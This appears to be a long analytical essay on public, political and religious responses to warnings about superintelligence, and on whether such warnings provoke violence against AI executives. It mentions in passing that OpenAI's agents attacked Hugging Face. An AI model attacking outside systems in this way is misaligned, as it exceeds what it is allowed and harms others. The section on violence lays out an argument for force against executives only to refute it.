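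No one can yet say what share of the opposition to AI is about superintelligence, because people can pick several fears from a list, and the one they mention most often may not be the one that makes them go to a meeting. In a British trial, extinction was the harm least likely to move people to act, which suggests that it drives a smaller share of activists than of people worried about AI. Campaigners who open with chatbots that befriend children are relying on this difference between what worries people and what moves them to act.

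### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The idea of superintelligence has nevertheless influenced politics on its own a few times, sometimes with little public involvement. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that within two weeks of the 2023 statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded with proposals for global AI governance. He said the alarm bells were loudest from the developers themselves. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided about whether AI would transform society at all.

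The public was much more involved in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post had 159 million views within days. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

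Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to make a superintelligence safe. His reply had another 41 million views.

Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, including in a talk in 2022, but few people outside the field had noticed. The message had hardly changed, so something else must explain why Coxon's warning drew more attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September the public was more easily alarmed, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and partly because AI had produced striking results in mathematics. Coxon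 had also given up his job to speak out. Newton notes that when AI companies issue such warnings themselves, people can easily suspect them of marketing.

*Self-improving AGI* had predicted something like this once machines made the idea believable. If that is what happened, the machines themselves caused much of the shift in opinion. Keeping Hubinger quiet in 2022 would have achieved very little, and by 2026 the attack on Hugging Face was public.

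The political results are harder to trace. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the days after the post, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation that week, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack. Early in the month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The bill is the clearest case of opposition to superintelligence itself, but Newton does not credit Coxon with it, and Sanders justified it with frightening stories about companies losing control of their technology. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that world leaders discussed AI later in September at the United Nations and at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Governments plan such meetings long in advance, so Coxon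 deserves little credit for them either.

General attitudes to AI hardly moved. On 30 September Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. Coxon's post, Hubinger's reply and the attack on Hugging Face all fell between the two polls. The question was about daily life, and a person could become terrified of superintelligence while still finding a chatbot useful for writing letters. But a general revulsion against AI ought to have raised that figure.

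Investors did not pull out either, although Miller had expected them to in a moral backlash. In November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market launch ever, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The day before the launch, critics including Nobel laureates had published a statement condemning the risks the company was taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories.

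### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 the argument turned to whether people should let a superintelligence make decisions for them and willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills reported that some people inside Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

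Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post on X, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

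This quarrel was about superintelligence and hardly at all about jobs or electricity. Because the people quarrelling were executives, it is poor evidence of what the public thinks, though better evidence of what executives expect the public to think. All of them wanted to be on the side of human control, and the one whose company was accused of the opposite denied it within hours. They evidently believed that handing government to a machine would be very unpopular.

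They may well be right, and this could be the hardest objection to superintelligence to overcome. A company could answer someone who fears extinction by proving that its machine is safe, if it ever manages to. That proof wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to being ruled by a machine at all, however wise and gentle it is. This is one of the moral objections that worried Yudkowsky in 2000, and plenty of people who don't belong to any church hold it. Pollsters could measure how common it is by asking people whether they would accept the rule of a machine that was certain to govern well.

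### Elite panic

Supporters of silence could be overestimating the public reaction, as officials often do in disasters. Sociologists have usually found that people in danger behave fairly sensibly and help one another, including strangers, rather than trampling each other as crowds do in films. Yet early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

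*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes three relationships between powerful people and panic: they fear that the public will panic, they cause panic, or they panic themselves. One of its examples is the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* uses this idea to explain why leaders withhold information in a crisis. They distrust the public and know it will judge them by events they can't control.

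Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". They offer examples and a way of thinking about them, but do not measure how far leaders overestimate panic, so nobody can use their article to work out how much to discount Yudkowsky's fears. A flood or an anthrax letter also differs from a forecast because it is already here and people can see roughly what to do about it.

Their argument fits some of the early fears fairly well, such as Yudkowsky's fear of "future panic". After Coxon's post, millions of people read that an expert put the chance of human extinction within a decade at one in ten. SmarterArticles imagines the typical reader mentioning this to whoever was in the room and asking a chatbot to draft an email within the hour. That is a guess, but it is more consistent with the polls than mass panic is.

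It fits the fear of organized opposition much less well, because someone who reads about superintelligence, thinks it over and votes for a candidate who would ban it has not panicked. If anything, the research on disasters should worry a Singularitarian, because it suggests that frightened people cooperate well, as the neighbours who formed hundreds of groups against data centres in a single winter seem to have done.

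AI executives now appear to fear the public for more practical reasons. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for "a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event." They expected something like a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they were hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they could shape the resulting laws. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it considered none of them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Such a revolt would not depend on anyone having heard of superintelligence, because people would be reacting to the loss of basic services.

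## Has there been a religious backlash?

Supporters of silence expected religious people to be among their opponents. In 2000 Yudkowsky listed televangelists and "honest religious fundamentalists" among the audiences that worried him. In 2011 *Self-improving AGI*'s author told commenters that people would still be "crazy, religious and irrational" in thirty years, and would never vote for an all-powerful machine.

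The writer again relied on polls about evolution, and counted as lost both the creationists and the 40% or so of Americans who believed that God had guided evolution. But the second group had fitted a scientific idea that once scandalized the churches into their faith, which is a reason to expect less of a backlash. One commenter thought people would believe almost anything if somebody kept explaining how they might benefit from it. The writer replied that religions had spent thousands of years adapting to what people want to hear, and that talk of AGI couldn't match their appeal.

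The prediction of a religious backlash is right only if believers object because of their faith, and more strongly than their secular neighbours do. A bishop's signature on a petition that a physicist also signed is weak evidence of such a backlash.

### Two promises of eternal life

Many supporters of the Singularity promised an end to death, so it is odd to claim that the idea doesn't tell people what they want to hear. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) argues that this promise follows the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the belief that machines will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will live forever by copying their minds into machines. His main examples are the books of Kurzweil and of the roboticist Hans Moravec.

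| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The trouble now | Evil makes good people suffer | Our bodies make us slow, forgetful and mortal |
| The rescue | God defeats evil soon, as he always planned | Technology overcomes the body soon, and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, shared with superintelligent machines |
| The saved | They receive glorified, angelic bodies | They live as software |
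| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them so closely that the copies count as the same people |

Most of these authors reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner compared transhumanist hopes with popular evangelical accounts of the future, such as Hal Lindsey's. James Hughes, who ran a transhumanist-leaning institute on ethics and technology, feared that the two kinds of belief would collide. He saw "a growing likelihood of violent confrontation" because every side was convinced that the fate of humanity was at stake.

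Geraci found something closer to attraction than to a religious backlash, although a clash was reasonable to expect because two movements that offer eternal life can easily become rivals. He thought that centuries of apocalyptic belief had made Americans readier to listen to Kurzweil, whose story was familiar to them. In 2009, a film about Kurzweil was one of 24 that New York's Tribeca festival accepted from more than 2,200, and its advance tickets sold out.

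Geraci's other example is Japan, where religion helped people to welcome robots. Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, finds sacred power in manufactured things as well as in rocks and rivers. When some factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests performed rituals and workers brought the machines flowers. In 1928 some Japanese people prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. These examples suggest that religious people don't necessarily dislike thinking machines, but a factory robot isn't a superintelligence, so we can't infer how Shinto priests would react to one.

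Some people inside the movement worried about its religious side long before any church took an interest. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled a thread on his mailing list called "Singularity-worship", which he believed Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, had started. Sandberg warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky had found it unbelievable that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. He conceded the point after a professor who liked his essay on the subject said he might retire. Yudkowsky still used religious language later, writing in the *Plan* that he wanted his institute to lead a "Silicon Crusade" among the technology millionaires.

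### A priesthood of engineers

Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who spent years criticizing transhumanists on his blog, thought the resemblance to religion was politically harmful. He called their way of talking "superlative" because they inflated practical questions, such as who will be able to afford a new medical treatment, into talk of immortality, limitless wealth and godlike intelligence. He argued that people who accept this picture are tempted to defer to a kind of priesthood, the few who say they understand what is coming, when they should be arguing about who gains and loses from each technology.

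Yudkowsky's *Plan* fits this charge rather well, since he wanted to leave the final decisions about the machine to its engineers and saw no use in a worldwide vote. Carrico's complaint also differs from the one Yudkowsky expected from preachers, who might say that the Singularitarians worship a false god. Carrico worried that they would stop other people from having a say.

A commenter called "Utilitarian" answered him at length, agreeing that promises of immortality went too far and that transhumanists tended to neglect politics. But the commenter argued that similar hopes lead people to take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics, and only antibiotics cure infections, so somebody has to examine the arguments for the Singularity to find out which one it resembles.

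Another participant replied that nobody inside the movement could examine them impartially, because it was a cult. This participant recalled that a member of the SL4 mailing list had blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody on the list had found this strange. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had close to zero chance of destroying the world this way, but pointed out that a cult needs an infallible leader. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the others criticized one another's ideas, and their most capable followers didn't treat any of them as infallible.

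Utilitarian is right that a resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. Geraci doesn't claim that it does, and he wanted open debate about these ideas whether or not they were accurate. The resemblance is still a good reason to check for wishful thinking, especially when a forecaster hopes to be alive on the date he predicts. Carrico's political point doesn't depend on the forecast being wrong, because people have even more reason to want a say in a superintelligence if one is coming.

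### What the Vatican has said

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), to AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative letters a pope can write. In this one, he called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than for profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

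On 30 October he spoke to a group of AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. His address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), makes five points:

1. The future of AI is not fixed. People are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, where necessary, refusing some of its uses.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personality could hide the responsibility of the people behind them, and leave anyone they harm facing an entity without a face.
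3. Decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control. He encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
4. Everyone should share the benefits, which include medical care and knowledge, and especially those most in need.
5. The principles are mostly known already. What the world lacks is institutions, above all international ones, that can put them into practice.

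This is a list of conditions, and Leo would not ask for a fairer share of AI if he thought it was wicked in itself. Under the first point, however, he added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. Critics see superintelligence as the second kind of system, so a company trying to build it is unlikely to find the remark encouraging.

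The Vatican organized the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, the secular nonprofit behind the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chairman, hopes the Vatican can steer AI onto "a better pro-human path", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that the leading developers admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed.

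There had been a similar alliance in July, when about 200 people, including Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates, adopted a joint declaration at the end of a three-day conference held mostly at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo (Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*). The declaration includes a call to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). But the signatories' main concern was weapons, and people can want to keep AI away from nuclear missiles without having any view on the Singularity.

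### Protestants, Jews and other believers

American evangelicals are a better test of the prediction, because they include most of the televangelists and many of the creationists. Their leaders took up the subject early and calmly. In 2019 about 65 of them endorsed a statement of principles in which they expected AI to bring "unprecedented possibilities" as well as risks. Christianity Today (2019) reported that they wanted to prepare the church before AI affected it.

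The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, followed with a resolution in 2023. The delegates asked for "the utmost care and discernment" and welcomed the opportunities. They did not condemn the making of artificial minds, although Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* quotes the resolution's premise that "God alone has the power to create life", a belief that might lead someone to do so.

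By June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders were advising churches on their own use of AI. In Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement* (2026), they warn that these tools carry the values of their makers and urge Christians to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost". Whether a pastor should let a chatbot help with a sermon is a real problem, but it has little to do with superintelligence.

In May 2025 two prominent evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in favour of quickly developing AI that would cure diseases, but they opposed building autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control. Christian and Jewish leaders have since jointly demanded that nobody build a superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe, that people can control it and that the public wants it (Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under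 human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*).

Those three conditions are nearly the same as the ones in the Future of Life Institute's secular statement. The leaders added that people "must refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". An atheist could readily sign on to the three conditions but might find the rule against worship unnecessary.

Muslim and Buddhist leaders have mostly spoken through joint documents. The Vatican drew up the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Eastern religions followed at Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and respect for privacy, deal with everyday AI, so signing it doesn't show what these leaders think of a machine far cleverer than people.

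### Thiel's Antichrist

The most dramatic religious attack in this dispute was aimed at Yudkowsky, an opponent of AI development. In the autumn of 2025 Peter Thiel, an investor who had once given money to Yudkowsky's institute, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. In recordings obtained by newspapers, Thiel suggested that the Antichrist of our time would be someone who wanted to stop science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

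He reasoned roughly that modern technology could destroy the world and that people are frightened of this. He thought a leader who talks constantly about the danger, and promises peace and safety, could persuade them to accept a world government strong enough to control technology. He believed that government would be a tyranny no one could escape.

Fear does help tyrants, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need a lot of enforcement. But governments already restrict nuclear weapons by treaty without having formed a world government. A superintelligence would also fit the role of false saviour at least as well as its critics would, since some of its supporters hope it will abolish death and govern us wisely.

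Yudkowsky had worried that preachers would denounce the people who build AI, but Thiel, a Christian billionaire, denounced Yudkowsky for trying to stop them. Religious leaders have shown little sign of following Thiel. Leo's fifth and, in his view, most urgent point was a request for stronger international institutions, which Thiel had taught his audience to fear.

### Leaders and congregations

A statement by church leaders may not reflect what their members think. In a survey reported by Lifeway (2026), 28% of American Protestant churchgoers said they weren't concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about 61% who were concerned. But the question was about their religion, and someone who worries about computer-written sermons may never have thought about superintelligence.

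Political polls give a rough, indirect check on whether there has been a religious backlash. Conservative Americans are more likely than liberals to go to church, so a backlash should have made conservatives more afraid of AI. Yet in the YouGov surveys it was liberals who grew more worried that AI might end humanity. Plenty of liberals are religious too, and party loyalty may have hidden some conservative unease. Still, a large religious backlash would probably have shown up in these figures. A pollster could settle the matter by asking believers and non-believers whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and then asking those who object why.

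So far religious bodies have mostly attached moral conditions to AI, and on superintelligence they have tended to join its secular critics. A Singularitarian of 2000 would still see priests and rabbis who help to prevent a superintelligence as just as much of an obstacle, even if their arguments are secular. But the 2011 essay was wrong about why they would object. It attributed the opposition to irrational believers who couldn't understand the idea, whereas these leaders seem to understand it about as well as Russell does.

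Religious leaders have also been responding to a different message. Yudkowsky's *Plan* was about how people would react to the promise of a glorious new kind of mind. Since 2023, religious leaders have mostly heard a warning that a few companies may build something they can't control. A warning against trusting too much in something we have made ourselves is easy for a Christian or a Jew to accept, because it sounds like the biblical warnings against idols.

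They would find the old promise much harder to accept. Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical, in a passage he quoted to the scientists, that artificial intelligences have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know love or friendship from the inside. If that is true of every machine, a mind copied into a computer would be only an imitation of a person, and Kurzweil's followers would be giving up their lives for it rather than escaping death. The Christian and Jewish leaders also insist that AI can serve humanity only by "remaining a tool", which would rule out a machine that governed us, however well it did so.

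## Do warnings about superintelligence lead to violence?

De Garis predicted that people who feared superintelligent machines would assassinate the heads of AI companies and then go to war with their supporters. Opposition to AI has been overwhelmingly peaceful so far. But in April 2026 prosecutors accused a young man of trying to kill the head of OpenAI, and police say he was carrying an essay about human extinction.

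### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate alight but injured nobody. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) identifies the attacker as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. She alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and told the guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

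According to Villalobos, officers found him carrying a document that opposed AI and gave the names and addresses of executives and investors. One of its three parts was about the danger that AI would wipe out humanity. In another, she alleges, he admitted trying to kill Altman and encouraged others to commit similar crimes. If he wrote the document, fear of extinction was at least part of his stated reason for the attack.

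He faces federal and state charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.) The local US attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* lists eight state charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. The alleged targets were Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted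 murder* (2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having a mental health crisis and had publicly supported peaceful measures. PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst of a mental health crisis* reports that Ward had earlier called the case a "property crime, at best". Ward also said that Moreno-Gama is autistic, which is not a mental illness and doesn't explain an attack.

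ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge pauses the prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, but his lawyers were not asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. News organizations had reported no verdict by early December 2026, and the law presumes him innocent.

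Police also considered whether he had help. In June they were looking for an unidentified woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call may have been innocent. If he had an accomplice, the attack would be harder to attribute to one man's psychosis.

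### Other attacks and threats

Two nights after the firebombing, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, after shots were fired near Altman's house. The Spectator reports that OpenAI called the shooting unrelated to Altman. Early reports did not establish a motive, so it would be a mistake to count the shooting as a second attack by someone afraid of superintelligence.

Another shooting that month had a clearer motive. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Fortune (2026). The note was about a local building project, not superintelligence.

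*Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Fortune, 2026) describes an earlier alert in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place because a man had threatened to attack them at its San Francisco offices. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, disappeared the same day. He was due in court that day for blocking OpenAI's doors, and Techdirt reports that a judge issued a warrant for his arrest over the protest, not the threat.

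Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner earlier that week because he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. No court has tested these allegations. The group had also warned the police and the AI companies. In a press release for the trial, Kirchner had said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved and of everyone else on Earth. Someone who takes that comparison literally may come to see violence as self-defence.

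### Who is to blame?

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, was among those who blamed the warnings for the attack on Altman's home. He and others held that telling people they are certain to die leads predictably to violence. Their worry makes most sense if a listener reasons like this:

1. If these companies build a superintelligence, everyone will die.
2. The companies are going to build it, and no lawful means will stop them.
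3. People may use force to save innocent lives when nothing else will work.
4. Therefore people may use force against the companies' executives.

Most people accept something like step 3, since the law allows people to defend themselves and others. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument assumes the force would work. If somebody killed Altman, OpenAI would appoint a new head, and its engineers and competitors would carry on. The killing would also make it much harder to campaign for a ban. Anyone sure that superintelligence would kill everyone therefore has a particularly strong reason to oppose such attacks.

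Yudkowsky's critics point to his 2023 article for *Time*, in which he wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, which is very different from one man attacking a house. Still, an angry reader might remember the airstrike but not that it was meant to enforce a treaty.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide pause in building the most powerful AI, replied that it rejects violence, as did several safety researchers. They argued that closing peaceful channels would make violence more likely, because frightened people would have nothing else to try. This is plausible, but the April case is poor evidence for it. Moreno-Gama knew about the peaceful channels if Ward is right that he had supported peaceful measures. If he was also psychotic, he may have been unable to weigh his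 options.

Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, takes a position closer to Tan's in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams wants discussion of AI to be "based on facts and not fear," but that advice is hard to apply because people disagree about the facts. Hubinger can state his estimate of the risk of extinction soberly, but he can't make it reassuring without misleading people. More useful advice would be to keep the forecast and drop the talk of murderers. That would also pass Yudkowsky's old invariance test.

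After the attack, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, criticized two extremes, the people who promise everyone a life of leisure by the beach and the "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity (Fortune (2026)). Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home, Will AI CEOs Go on the Offensive?*, Nguyen (2026) replied that Altman would first have to reckon with what his own company does, such as its work for national security and its enormous demand for energy. Neither of those would justify an attack on anyone. Altman was also an awkward person to complain about frightening rhetoric, because he had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

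Some extremism researchers partly blame the companies' optimism. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's view that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives. In the argument above, the warnings supply step 1, but the talk of inevitability supplies much of step 2. A person who believes only step 1 still has peaceful options, such as writing to a legislator. So Tan and Veilleux-Lepage could both be partly right, and the most dangerous message would be one that combined warnings with claims of inevitability, as Vinge's did in 1993.

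*Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counter-terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, argues more broadly that AI is changing labour markets and institutions in ways that have historically come before political violence. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) describes two things that could make this worse: an "accountability gap", where nobody clearly answers for the harm AI does, and a "tempo problem", where the technology changes faster than the law can. If this explanation is right, attacks would probably happen even if nobody mentioned extinction. It fits the Indianapolis shooting quite well, but the April case less well, since Villalobos mentions no lost job or unwanted data centre.

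### One attacker among 100 million listeners

An attack by one person who heard a warning about superintelligence is almost no evidence of how the warning affects the average listener. Suppose 100 million people have heard a serious warning and one of them has attacked somebody. Even if the warning caused the attack, the other 99,999,999 attacked nobody, and some of them may have become more peaceful, for instance by joining a campaign with strict rules against violence.

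We can't estimate the rate of attacks precisely from one attack. If attacks happen independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average number from an audience of that size is about 0.025 to 5.6, or from one attacker per 4 billion listeners to one per 18 million.

It is even harder to tell whether the warning made a difference. Suppose that without any warnings we would expect an average of 0.5 attacks on AI executives over some period, from people with other grievances, and that the warnings double this to one. The chance of exactly one attack is then 30% without the warnings and 37% with them, a ratio of only about 1.2. Anyone who was undecided before 10 April should therefore have remained nearly undecided afterwards.

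Yet a doubling would matter a great deal to the people at risk, because on the same numbers it would raise the chance of at least one attack from 39% to 63%. A survey of listeners would never detect an effect that involved about one person in 200 million, but the added risk would justify more guards for Altman. Tan's word "predictably" is therefore defensible for a very large audience, even though nobody could predict which listener would turn violent or show from one case that the warnings were the cause.

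It isn't always wrong to say something that will predictably lead to harm. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and many of them call it murder. Anti-abortion attackers have killed at least 11 people since 1993. Those deaths are a good reason for the movement to condemn violence and watch for dangerous members, but few people would conclude that opponents of abortion should stop saying what they believe. The case also suggests that millions of people can believe for decades that something terrible is happening while only a handful of them kill anyone over it.

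### Violence before most people had heard the idea

Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The injured included a computer scientist at Yale. Vinge presented his paper on the Singularity in 1993, when Kaczynski had been sending bombs for 15 years, so warnings about superintelligence can't have led him to start.

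The terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano, writing for ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, finds three recurring themes in the history of opposition to technology. People have seen technology as a threat to their livelihoods, as an oppressive power that cuts them off from nature and from each other, and as a threat to humanity's existence. Kaczynski mainly held the second view. He did expect people to depend more and more on machines' decisions, but objected to this as another loss of freedom.

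Kaczynski's case shows that somebody can attack technologists without being prompted by warnings about superintelligence. But he had read critics of technology such as the French philosopher Jacques Ellul and used their ideas, so his case doesn't show that ideas are harmless. If people kept silent about superintelligence, a would-be attacker would still have plenty of other reasons.

Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) describes a later bombing that is closer to the present dispute. In August 2011, a mail bomb injured two scientists at a technological institute in Mexico, one of them seriously. The group that claimed responsibility opposed nanotechnology, and one of its stated fears was that tiny self-copying machines could escape and consume the living world, a possibility that advocates of nanotechnology had also raised. This is some evidence for Tan's side,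 since the group's reasons included a warning about an existential risk. But the group hated technological civilization as a whole, and might well have attacked a different laboratory if it had never heard the warning.

GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, also notes that executives and researchers were targets long before the attack on Altman's home. It divides the violence into attacks on infrastructure and companies and attacks on people who represent technology. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, thinks this violence is becoming more visible in Europe and North America. His examples include an arson attack by insurrectionary anarchists on a construction site in November 2025. Such anarchists generally want to bring down both the state and industry, and the risk of extinction from AI is at most one of their reasons.

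HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* likewise warns against treating anti-technology extremism as a single ideology. Its recent examples include the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the same circles as LessWrong and took the danger from AI seriously. Prosecutors have linked people in the group to several killings. The victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent who had nothing to do with building AI, so even in this case fear of superintelligence explains little about the choice of victims.

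### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Warnings about superintelligence could influence whom a violent person targets, even if they never make a peaceful person violent. People in psychosis often build their delusions out of whatever their society is talking about. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, the idea of superintelligence may have given him a target without making him dangerous. In that case, silence might have protected Altman but led Moreno-Gama to target someone else.

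He may also have been imitating the 2024 killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, which prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of committing. The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* reports that before the attack he had posted online about doing to technology executives what Mangione allegedly did. Some activists praised Moreno-Gama in the same terms. The UnitedHealthcare killing had nothing to do with AI, but the praise for it could have taught an unstable person that violence against executives brings admiration.

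These explanations lead us to expect different things:

| If this is the main cause | We should find that |
|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction | Threats against AI staff rise soon after a widely seen warning, and attackers had shown no interest in violence before they heard one |
| Talk of inevitability | People approve of violence more when they hear that nothing can stop AI than when they hear the same warning with a lawful remedy |
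| Mental illness, with AI supplying only the target | Attackers were already ill or already drawn to violence, and attacks on AI staff partly replace attacks on others |
| Imitation of earlier attackers | Threats follow publicity about attacks more closely than publicity about AI |
| Anger about jobs, electricity or wealth | Attackers write mostly about those, and many have never thought about superintelligence |

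Researchers could test the second row with an experiment. They would randomly assign people to read a warning alone, a warning with the claim that AI is inevitable, or a warning with a realistic plan for a treaty, and then ask whether they support violence. Surveys tend to overstate support for violence because some people answer carelessly, and approving of an attack is very different from carrying one out. Comparing the groups would still be informative.

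Threats are more useful than attacks for most of the other rows because there are more of them. AI companies could give researchers dated records of the threats they receive, with the names removed. September 2026, when Coxon resigned, would be a good month to examine, but the attack on Hugging Face was also in the news then, so a rise in threats that month would not prove that Coxon's warning caused it.

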